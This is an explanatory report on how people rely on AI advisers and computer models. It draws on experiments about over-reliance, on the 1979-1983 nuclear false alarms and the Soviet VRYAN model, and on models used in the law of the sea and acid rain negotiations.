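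Suppose a person working alone is right in 70% of cases and her AI adviser is right in 80%. In 24% of cases only the adviser is right, and in 14% only she is. If she switches to the adviser's answer in 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, her accuracy rises to 87.4%. More generally, if she switches in a share r of the first group and a share w of the second, she beats the adviser when 0.24r - 0.14w is greater than 0.10.

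The condition is easier to meet when she is more accurate than the adviser. If w is 0.1 and the accuracies are those above, she must accept at least 48% of the adviser's corrections to achieve synergy. If she is instead right 80% of the time and the adviser 70%, she needs to accept only about 17%, because her own answers are already more accurate. The pattern in the 2024 analysis may therefore come partly from this arithmetic, and not only from skilled people being better judges of advice.

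All of this assumed that the official and the adviser make errors independently. The gain shrinks as they make more of the same mistakes, and eventually vanishes. In the table, their accuracies stay at 70% and 80%, and only the share of cases in which both are wrong varies.

| Both wrong | Best possible J | J with r = 0.9 and w = 0.3 | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent errors) | 94% | 87.4% | 90% |
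| 15% | 85% | 82% | 81% |
| 20% (adviser errs only where she does) | 80% | 79% | 78% |

In the last row, the official is never right when the adviser is wrong, so even if she accepted every correction, she would only match the adviser. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. A model trained on the same reports that the ministry's analysts read, like the one Brenner imagines for the Cuban missile crisis, could be close to this case. The official would do better with a less accurate adviser whose errors were independent of hers. With the same r and w, and such an adviser that is right only 75% of the time, she would be right 85% of the time.

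People and AI can also each do part of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tried this. Hemmer and colleagues built a system that classified the images it expected to judge better than a person would and passed the rest to the person. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Lee and colleagues had physical therapists correct an AI's analysis of a patient's features before the AI produced an assessment. These assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. But when Lai and colleagues had people edit AI summaries, the edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone.

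### Making people think before they accept advice

Since the official's gain depends on r and w, a remedy should lower w without lowering r. One candidate is cognitive forcing, a step at the moment of decision that makes people pause before accepting an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained the substitutes it suggested. In one forcing design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and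 in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once. The forcing groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

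Across all meals, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with immediate advice and 42% without AI. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so forcing's 19-point improvement on those meals should have raised the overall score by nearly five points. It rose by only one, so participants in the forcing designs probably did about five points worse when the advice was right. They seem to have become more sceptical of all advice, which lowered both r and w. That could still be worthwhile for a government if following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

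Participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. A thirty-second delay matters little to a minister with an hour to decide, but it could matter a great deal to an officer watching for missiles. Asking the minister for her own judgement first takes longer, because somebody has to brief her on the evidence before she sees the model's estimate.

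The experiment found no significant difference between the forcing designs, so it gives no reason to prefer asking for a judgement first over making people wait. Answering first is not enough by itself to prevent over-reliance. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and some people still switched from right answers to wrong ones.

Cognitive forcing may also work less well in expert decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that such people tended to benefit less from forcing, although it helped them spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

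### Explanations, confidence scores and evidence

Explanations may be a gentler remedy, because people could use them to spot faulty reasoning. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy, but the 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI's advice came with an explanation. Generative models may write more useful explanations than older systems did, or the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Even if explanations do improve decisions, they could do so by leading people to follow more right advice, without helping them reject any more wrong advice.

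Whether explanations help may depend on how much effort it takes to check them. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A lawyer can check an explanation that quotes a treaty clause by reading the clause, but an explanation of why a ceasefire will fail may be as hard to check as the forecast itself. Lyell and Coiera raised the same difficulty about diagnosis.

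Confidence scores made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either, but a more recent experiment suggests that people do respond to them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants checked eight claims, each with a true-or-false verdict from a language model. They accepted the verdict 63% of the time when the model's stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low certainty went equally often with right and wrong verdicts. Participants were therefore reacting to stated certainty that was unrelated to accuracy, much as the West Point cadets reacted to claims about testing.

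The number was also easy to misread. In one example, the model labelled a claim false with "31% certainty". The researchers had calculated this figure from the spread of the model's probabilities over possible answers, so it was not the chance that the verdict was right. If it had been, "true" would have been the better answer. A minister who sees such a score needs to know how often verdicts with that score have turned out to be right.

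Warren and colleagues also let participants click to open two evidence documents beside every verdict. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time, so placing the evidence on the same screen may encourage people to open it. Participants accepted 73% of right verdicts, but also 36% of wrong ones.

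We can't tell from these figures how people decide when they see evidence instead of a verdict, because everyone saw both. Rejecting a verdict also meant choosing to "do more research", which had no downside for participants but would take up a minister's time. The pilot sessions give some indication of how people use evidence, though only five people took part. When the researchers simply asked whether each claim was true, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. A proper experiment would still have to compare evidence alone with evidence plus a verdict.

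Unexpectedly, participants in this experiment were less likely to open all the evidence when they received an explanation. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts. In a ministry, a fluent summary may mean that fewer officials read the cables behind it. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability, so a careless or dishonest author could easily mislead them.

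### Measuring reliance on a language model

Researchers can only test remedies if they can measure reliance, and the simplest measures are misleading. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main measures. The agreement rate is how often a person's final answer matches the advice. In the worked example, an official who never looked at the advice would still agree with it 62% of the time, because both would be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%. The switch fraction, which Horowitz and Kahn used, excludes this chance agreement by counting only changes of answer, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

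For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's. If a minister first puts the risk of war at 20%, reads a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. None of these measures shows whether she relied on the advice too much. To find that out, researchers have to measure reliance on right advice separately from reliance on wrong advice, as r and w do.

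When the adviser is a language model, it is hard to tell even whether someone has accepted its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model may argue for two options without choosing, or mix sound facts with a weak inference. A minister might accept the argument and reject the recommendation, or do the reverse. Over a long conversation, an early suggestion may shape her later questions, so there is no single moment when she accepts or rejects advice. Researchers can instead compare her draft with the model's text, track which claims she checks, or plant errors and see whether she notices them.

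Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that over-reliance would mean relying on the model and failing to achieve the desired result. This definition is too broad for decisions under uncertainty, because it would count reasonable reliance as over-reliance whenever the result was bad.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Every experiment in the two meta-analyses measured performance, usually with a known right answer or a score. A minister's vote on peacekeepers has neither, so nobody can calculate r or w from her real decisions. Her ministry can still estimate them in exercises, by giving officials past cases with known outcomes and planting errors in the advice. The officials would have to not remember the cases, and the model would have to not have seen them in training. Even then, the estimates might not hold in a crisis unlike the past cases.

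The arithmetic of shared errors applies better to governance, because a ministry can look for some sources of shared error without knowing the right answer. It can check whether the model and the analysts used the same reports, and whether the analysts wrote their estimates before they saw the model's. If an official records her own view before seeing the advice, the ministry can later see how much the advice changed it. That record is useful even if having to write down her view first did not improve her decision.

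Average accuracy may also be the wrong goal. Vaccaro and colleagues note that even when an AI is more accurate on average, keeping people involved can be worthwhile if they catch rare but very damaging errors. The results on wrong advice give little reason to assume that officials catch such errors, so this needs to be tested.

Turchi and colleagues, like Rittel and Webber, stress that policy goals are often contested. They recommend evaluating the process as well as the outcome, including whether people keep real control and whether anyone can trace who contributed what. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no experimental evidence that a better process leads to better decisions. Still, many political decisions contain factual questions that events will settle, such as how many troops arrive by a certain date, and a ministry can score advice on those. It cannot score advice on how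 much risk to its soldiers it should accept to protect foreign civilians. If a minister moves halfway towards a model's recommendation on that question, the record shows that the model influenced her, but not whether she should have moved.

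## False computer warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

In 1979 and 1980, American officers had minutes to decide whether their computers' warnings of nuclear attack were real or caused by a fault. A Soviet officer faced the same question in 1983. When two warning screens are prone to the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The same is true of an adviser and the person it advises.

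The American warning system used satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines and ground radars that tracked objects in flight. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, processed the data. NORAD sent the results to other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

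### A practice attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. Bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

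*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains why the warning was so convincing. It looked like a strike designed to destroy command centres, bombers and missile silos, and it didn't seem to be a local glitch because several command posts could see it. Simulated data from a test had entered NORAD's live system, and the other posts were looking at NORAD's output. The satellites, which did not depend on that system, had detected no missiles.

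According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from when they first appeared to become confident that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the satellite check at six minutes. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Test software had somehow got into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, nevertheless called the failure preventable in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD later built a test centre separate from the live computers.

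### A faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes what followed. The duty staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The Strategic Air Command screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching. The Pentagon's screen then showed submarine-launched missiles.

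Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the posts were receiving warnings of different attacks. The warnings differed because the fault altered each post's messages at random, whereas in 1979 the posts had agreed because they all received the same false data.

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed chip, which cost 46 cents according to the National Security Archive, replaced some of the zeros with twos, so that 000 became 002 or 200. The chip was in the equipment that prepared messages for sending, not in the computer that analysed the sensor data. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had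 no display of the outgoing messages.

Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning reappeared. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that afternoon, records that some crews again started their engines. NORAD then changed the format of the line-check message and added a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. In 1985, the GAO found that false events were still occurring despite these changes.

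Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was never close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had evaluated the data correctly. They also defend the order to start the bombers' engines, because it protected the aircraft without sending them to attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false alarms could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Precautions can also alarm the other side. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good.

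### What one alarm is worth

Sagan's point about a crisis can be put into numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. After one alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is:

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) = about 1%

The result is low for such a good sensor because attacks are far rarer than false alarms. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms.

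A second sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first one's, would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors give the alarm, the chance of an attack is 98 in 108, or about 91%. If the second sensor has the same fault as the first, it repeats all the false alarms and the chance stays at 1%. If a common cause sets off both sensors in 10% of the first sensor's false alarms, two alarms together mean only about a 9% chance of attack.

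The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm.

| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | After one alarm | If an independent sensor also gives the alarm | If the independent sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

The last column describes what happened in 1979 and 1980, when the sensors had detected nothing. In quiet times, that makes an attack extremely unlikely. But a leader who already believed there was a 1% chance of attack that day would still see a 9% chance after the second sensor failed to confirm the warning, which could be frightening enough to act on.

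The American system's sensors were nearly independent because satellites detect the heat of rocket engines while radars track solid objects. A hot spot that triggers a false satellite warning should therefore not show up on radar as a missile. Hart and Goldwater call this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design. It was incomplete, however, because the other command posts received data directly only from the satellites and one type of radar, and got everything else through NORAD.

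Independent sensors can't prevent every false alarm. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the White House military assistant Odom describes a real Soviet launch from the Kuril Islands that March. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would have confirmed the launch, but officers needed to know where the missile would land. They ended the alarm after five minutes, once they determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

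False alarms were more common in practice than in the example. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week. Four of these alarms led to a conference that brought in more senior officers. That is one every four or five months, about seven times the rate of false alarms in the example. So much practice should make officers good at recognising a fault, but it could also make them careless. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about such events.

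### The Soviet model that counted power

The Soviet Union tried to get earlier warning of an attack by watching for the conditions that might lead to one. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in part in 2015, describes VRYAN, a KGB computer model named with the Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The KGB began using it in 1979. About 200 employees fed it data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received its results once a month.

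The model combined 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The weights reportedly drew on what Soviet experts believed had been decisive in the Second World War. A score of 60 would mean the Soviet Union was safe from an American first strike, and 70 would give it a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. In a partly censored passage, the Board adds that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40.

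This score measured strength, not US intentions. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. No country had ever launched a nuclear first strike against a nuclear power, so the analysts had no cases on which to test the assumption or the threshold. The single number did not reflect the deep uncertainty about whether the model was the right one.

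It is unclear how much the Politburo relied on the model, so nobody can say whether its members showed automation bias. The Board suspects that the model appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers, but it found no evidence that they tied the score to military plans. It is therefore uncertain whether a score below 40 would have led to a Soviet attack.

### Looking for signs of attack

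VRYAN was also the name of a huge effort to collect intelligence. In 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, made watching for signs of an American attack the agency's first priority. According to a speech that the National Security Archive (2018) published from Ukrainian KGB files, officers were "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike. Moscow sent KGB stations abroad lists of things to watch, including government offices, banks, slaughterhouses, post offices and the movement of gold and rare paintings.

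The Board describes how this effort could produce its own evidence. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. Officers in London did not believe that an attack was near, but they sent whatever matched the list. They were required to report blood drives, so they submitted a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which Moscow praised as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station sent a British newspaper's account of a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". The reports, which usually lacked context or a specific source, increased the leaders' fears, and the leaders demanded more of them.

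Suppose Moscow received 100 reports like the one about blood donors and thought each was 10% more likely if an attack was coming than if not. If analysts treated the reports as independent, their estimate of the chance of attack would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 12%. But the reports should change the estimate very little, because blood drives are common in peacetime and all 100 reports would have come from the same instruction to look for them.

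Requiring stations to report even when they had nothing new could have helped, because a station that looks for signs of an attack and finds none provides evidence against one. But the London station often missed its deadlines, and Moscow praised the alarming reports. The United States may also have contributed to the alarm. The Board quotes the FBI as noting that American agencies running double agents had sometimes supplied material that could suggest preparations for a pre-emptive attack.

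The Board uses the name VRYAN for both the model and the collection effort. It says that even innocuous stories entered the database, but does not show how much such a story could change the score. The evidence for the cycle of fear and reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the computer drove it. One of the Board's sources was Oleg Gordievsky, formerly second in command of the KGB's London station, who knew the reporting first-hand but was not in the Politburo.

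### How near the war scare came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units went on 30-minute readiness and stopped routine flights, apparently to keep aircraft available for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried and that the United States might have placed relations "on a hair trigger".

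American intelligence had reached the opposite conclusion. A CIA analysis of December 1983 held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 also dismissed Soviet statements of fear as propaganda. US agencies had detected no large-scale preparations for war during the exercise. The Board replied that the Soviet military had ordered many of its precautions in secret, which is a good argument against the propaganda theory because propaganda has to be seen to have an effect.

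There is considerable evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but much weaker evidence that they nearly went to war. Soviet documents released in 2018 add to the evidence of fear, although they show that some officials were more fearful than others. The Board itself found the depth of Soviet concern over Able Archer hard to gauge, and wrote that the situation could have become extremely dangerous if coincidences or faulty intelligence had led the Soviets to mistake the exercise for an attack. A false missile warning that week might have been such a coincidence. The table shows how differently a frightened leader could have interpreted such a warning.

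The Board mainly criticized American analysts for giving the president one confident answer. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation with its rough probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. An analyst could then think that Soviet fear was probably staged and still advise caution during exercises, because dismissing real fear might lead to war. The Board credited the officers in charge of Able Archer with reducing the danger by not responding to the Soviet alert, but noted that they had acted on instinct, without informed guidance.

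### Petrov's decision

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In interviews years later, Petrov said he doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve many more than five missiles, he thought the satellite system was too new to trust, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had been far from certain.

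The Board's history supports Petrov's doubt about the satellites, which had achieved full coverage of the American missile fields only that year. His other reasons are weaker. The radars on the Soviet border gave about 13 minutes' warning of land-based missiles, while the satellites gave about 30. For about the first quarter of an hour, the radars would have detected nothing even during a real attack, so the lack of a radar detection was not yet evidence of a false alarm. The small number of missiles was a useful clue, but the same reasoning would have misled officers at NORAD in 1979, when the test data showed the kind of massive attack that Petrov expected a real one to be.

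The story became public in the 1990s. A retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, also described the false alarm, but the account of Petrov's reasoning that night comes largely from Petrov himself. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. He could not launch missiles, and the Board believed that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise a launch. His superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation.

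Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that in November 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. By this account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned from a third call that it was a false alarm. But notes that his military assistant, William Odom, made at the time, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the calls took place that night. Brzezinski may have combined two alarms in his memory.

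Even from accurate accounts, we could learn little about how well people judge warnings, because all the alarms were false. An officer who dismissed every one without looking at the screen would have been right each time, but would also have missed a real attack. Hart and Goldwater, who had noticed an air of confusion after the command posts identified the false data in June 1980, also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began with a few stray errors.

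## Shared computer models in treaty negotiations

In some treaty talks, such as those over deep-seabed mining and acid rain in Europe, rival governments have worked from a single model that all of them could examine. The KGB, by contrast, kept its score of Soviet power secret, so no American could tell the Politburo that the score rested on a doubtful assumption.

### A mine that nobody had built

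Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the deep ocean. *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining* (Berman, Owley and Broad, 2026) quotes a 1967 speech in which Malta's ambassador to the United Nations said that exploiting the deep could lead to disaster or to prosperity for all peoples. The UN conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, had to settle who could mine outside national waters and what they would pay. No company had ever run a deep-sea mine, so the delegates had no financial records to consult.

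A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart had built a simulation of a deep-sea mining operation. Doelling (1978) describes how it worked in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*. The user could change almost all of its nearly 200 inputs. Given the water depth, the program calculated the pumping power, pipe size and ship design, and then their costs. It scheduled the costs and income over time, subtracted tax and interest, and calculated the company's return.

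A delegate could check some of this by hand. The standard version of the mine collected three million short tons a year, and 1.5% of that was nickel, or 90 million pounds. The mine recovered 85.5 million pounds and sold them at $2 each for $171 million. Copper and cobalt brought annual revenue to $258 million, against running costs of about $100 million. The standard version assumed that the company sold no manganese, which made up over a quarter of the ore. The company spent about $560 million before its first sale, mostly on a processing plant on land.

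The main result was the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's income is worth as much as its costs. A company that can borrow at 10% gains from a project that returns 18%. The MIT group changed one assumption at a time to see how much the return changed.

| Assumption | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.1% |
| All revenue 25% lower | 9.5% |
| Ore with 2% nickel and copper instead of 2.8% | 11.2% |
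| Price of nickel 25% lower | 12.8% |
| Two-year delay after the company has invested | 13.0% |
| Capital cost 25% higher | 15.0% |
| Two-year delay before the company invests | 17.0% |

### A fee before any income

India wanted companies to pay a fee for the right to mine, and the United States refused. According to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, the two sides compromised after reviewing the MIT model. The handbook, by Roger Fisher and William Ury, reports that India proposed a fee of $60 million per site, due five years before the mine earned anything. In its account, the Indian delegate reconsidered when he saw how the fee would affect a mine's finances. The Americans, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, learned that a company could afford some fee.

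Doelling's figures imply that paying the $60 million fee at the start would have cut the company's return from 18% to about 15%, ignoring tax. A 25% overrun on the whole capital cost would have had about the same effect. To a company that expects 18% a year on its money, $60 million now is worth $137 million in five years, which is most of the mine's first-year revenue after running costs.

The same arithmetic suggests a compromise. Suppose the states receiving the money would be content with a return of 8% a year. To them, $60 million now is worth only $88 million in five years. If the company instead paid $110 million when production began, both sides would prefer that to the early fee. *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations that used models, and lists finding such joint gains among the ways a model can help negotiators. Another is letting a delegate say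 that a calculation convinced him, so that he can change his position without appearing to concede to his opponent.

The 1982 treaty reflects this reasoning. It set a fee of $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year after that, and tied the larger payments to a company's metal production or profit. However, the calculation leaves out one advantage of an early fee, which is that the states keep the money even if the mine never opens.

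Delegates first saw the model outside the formal sessions, when Quaker and Methodist groups invited them to informal seminars with the MIT team. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the talks on financial terms, drew on its results. Developing countries had some reason to be wary of an American model. Mining companies, banks and US government agencies had reviewed drafts, although the team developed more than 75% of its cost estimates independently of the main mining groups. MIT Sea Grant (1984) acknowledges funding from the US State Department for a later version. The model probably gained credibility because its results also undermined the American position.

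The evidence that the model changed minds comes from three accounts that are not independent. Raiffa, in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, calls the model "instrumental in resolving the dispute", but he ran training workshops with Fisher. Sebenius, who had served on the US delegation, was a colleague of the people who wrote the handbook. The terms of the treaty are consistent with these accounts, but the delegates might have dropped the $60 million fee even without the model, once the companies objected.

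### What happened to the mining industry

The negotiators agreed on the finances of mining, but the United States then rejected the treaty (Sebenius, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, 1984). Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) studied how 149 states wanted decisions about the seabed to be made, and found that these preferences explained why the main industrial countries withheld their support. A shared estimate of a mine's profits could not settle who should control the seabed. Sebenius had warned in 1982 that a model may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash. A 1994 agreement revised the seabed rules and dropped most of the payment terms before any company had paid under them.

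By then the companies had lost interest. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) found that their spending on seabed mining had virtually stopped after about 1980, and that most of the companies still involved were mainly securing legal claims to promising sites. Metal prices were weak, and nobody knew which law would apply. Estimates of the mine's cost had also risen. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) put the fixed capital cost of a mine of the same size at about $1 billion in 1980 dollars, twice the MIT figure. Inflation explains less than half of the difference.

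There was still no commercial mine in March 2026. That month, the council of the International Seabed Authority, the body in Jamaica that the treaty created, met to work on its unfinished mining rules (Hong, 2026, *Mining Code Countdown*). The campaign group Greenpeace (2026) notes that the Authority had not approved any contract for commercial extraction, even though Nauru had tried in 2021 to use a clause that might allow one before the rules were complete. The longest delay in the tests Doelling reports was two years before investment and two years after it.

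This does not show that the model was wrong. The 18% return depended on its assumptions, and the group's own tests showed how much the price of metal mattered. Delegates had good reason to rely on the model for the timing of payments, because an early fee hurts a company more than the same sum paid later, whatever the price of nickel. They had much less reason to rely on it to estimate how much money there would be to share, because that meant predicting metal prices decades ahead, under deep uncertainty.

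### Four models of the same mine

The Authority has had to work out a new system of payments, and this time the parties had several models. In January 2019, MIT compared four of them in a report that the International Seabed Authority (2022) published. The models were similar in design but gave very different results. The African Group of states had submitted one in which a company would earn 27% a year while paying a royalty of 2% for eight years and 4% after that. The Group's report concluded that returns would be high even with a royalty of 20%.

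DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) traces the disagreement to the models' input assumptions about how quickly a mine reaches full production, what the ore is worth, what refining costs and whether the company sells the manganese. These unknowns affected profits far more than the royalty rate did, so delegates who bargained over a percentage point of royalty were arguing about one of the less important numbers.

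MIT's newer model treats a mine as viable if it returns 17–18% a year, according to a 2019 note from the International Seabed Authority. By that standard, the 1978 mine was barely worth building, and a $60 million fee would have ruled it out. The standard also affects how the money is divided, because if investors would accept 14%, a royalty set to leave them 17% gives them money that could have gone to the rest of the world.

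In July 2023, Roth, Kirchain and Moore presented several approaches to fairness to a working group of the Authority (*Financial Payment System for Deep Sea Mining of Polymetallic Nodules*, 2023). One problem was that companies pay different amounts of corporate income tax, so the same royalty leaves some with more profit than others. MIT could calculate a payment that evened out this difference, but the states had to decide whether to even it out.

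### How RAINS worked

Sulphur from a power station can fall as acid hundreds of kilometres away, often in another country. In 1985 a group of states signed a protocol in Helsinki that required each to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. An equal percentage was simple to agree on, but it did not reflect where the sulphur fell or how much each cut cost.

Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria built RAINS, a computer model of acid rain in Europe. Representatives of twelve countries from both sides of the Cold War had founded the institute in 1972. Howard Raiffa, who took part in the founding talks, writes that its work was not supposed to benefit one nation over another. Western European governments then used RAINS in their acid rain negotiations, but the institute's staff stayed out of them.

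The model had four parts:

- **Emissions.** It estimated how much sulphur each country would release from its use of coal and oil.
- **Cost curves.** It ranked each country's ways of cutting sulphur from the cheapest to the most expensive, for example switching to cleaner fuel or fitting filters to power stations.
- **Transfer.** A table showed how much of each country's sulphur came down in each square of a map of Europe.
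- **Critical loads.** Another map showed the critical load in each square, which is the amount of deposition an ecosystem can bear without significant harm, as far as scientists know.

RAINS could then search for the cheapest set of cuts that brought deposition down to a chosen level everywhere on the map.

A case with two countries and one lake shows what such a search does. Countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. The lake receives 0.3 units for every unit that A emits and 0.1 for every unit that B emits, for a total of 40 units. The countries want to reduce this total by 4. Cutting emissions by one unit costs 6 in A and 1 in B. If x and y are the cuts in A and B, the problem is to minimize 6x + y while keeping 0.3x + 0.1y at 4 or more.

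| Plan | Cut in A | Cut in B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A cuts | 13.3 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Equal cuts | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Only B cuts | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The cheapest plan is for B to make all the reductions, because reducing the lake's deposition by one unit costs 10 in B (1 ÷ 0.1) and 20 in A (6 ÷ 0.3). B would then pay the full cost, although it causes only a quarter of the deposition and A causes the rest. If the lake is in A, B would be paying to clean up its neighbour's water.

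A could pay B to make the cuts. Raiffa recommends something similar within countries that open up to trade, with the many winners compensating the few losers. If A paid B anything between 30 and 60, both would be better off than under equal cuts. A payment of 30 would divide the cost in proportion to the pollution, with A bearing 30 and B bearing 10. But B might argue that A should pay the full 40 because the lake belongs to A, and A might argue that it owes nothing because B's power stations are old and dirty. Negotiators can use the model to calculate what each arrangement would cost, but not to determine which one is fair.

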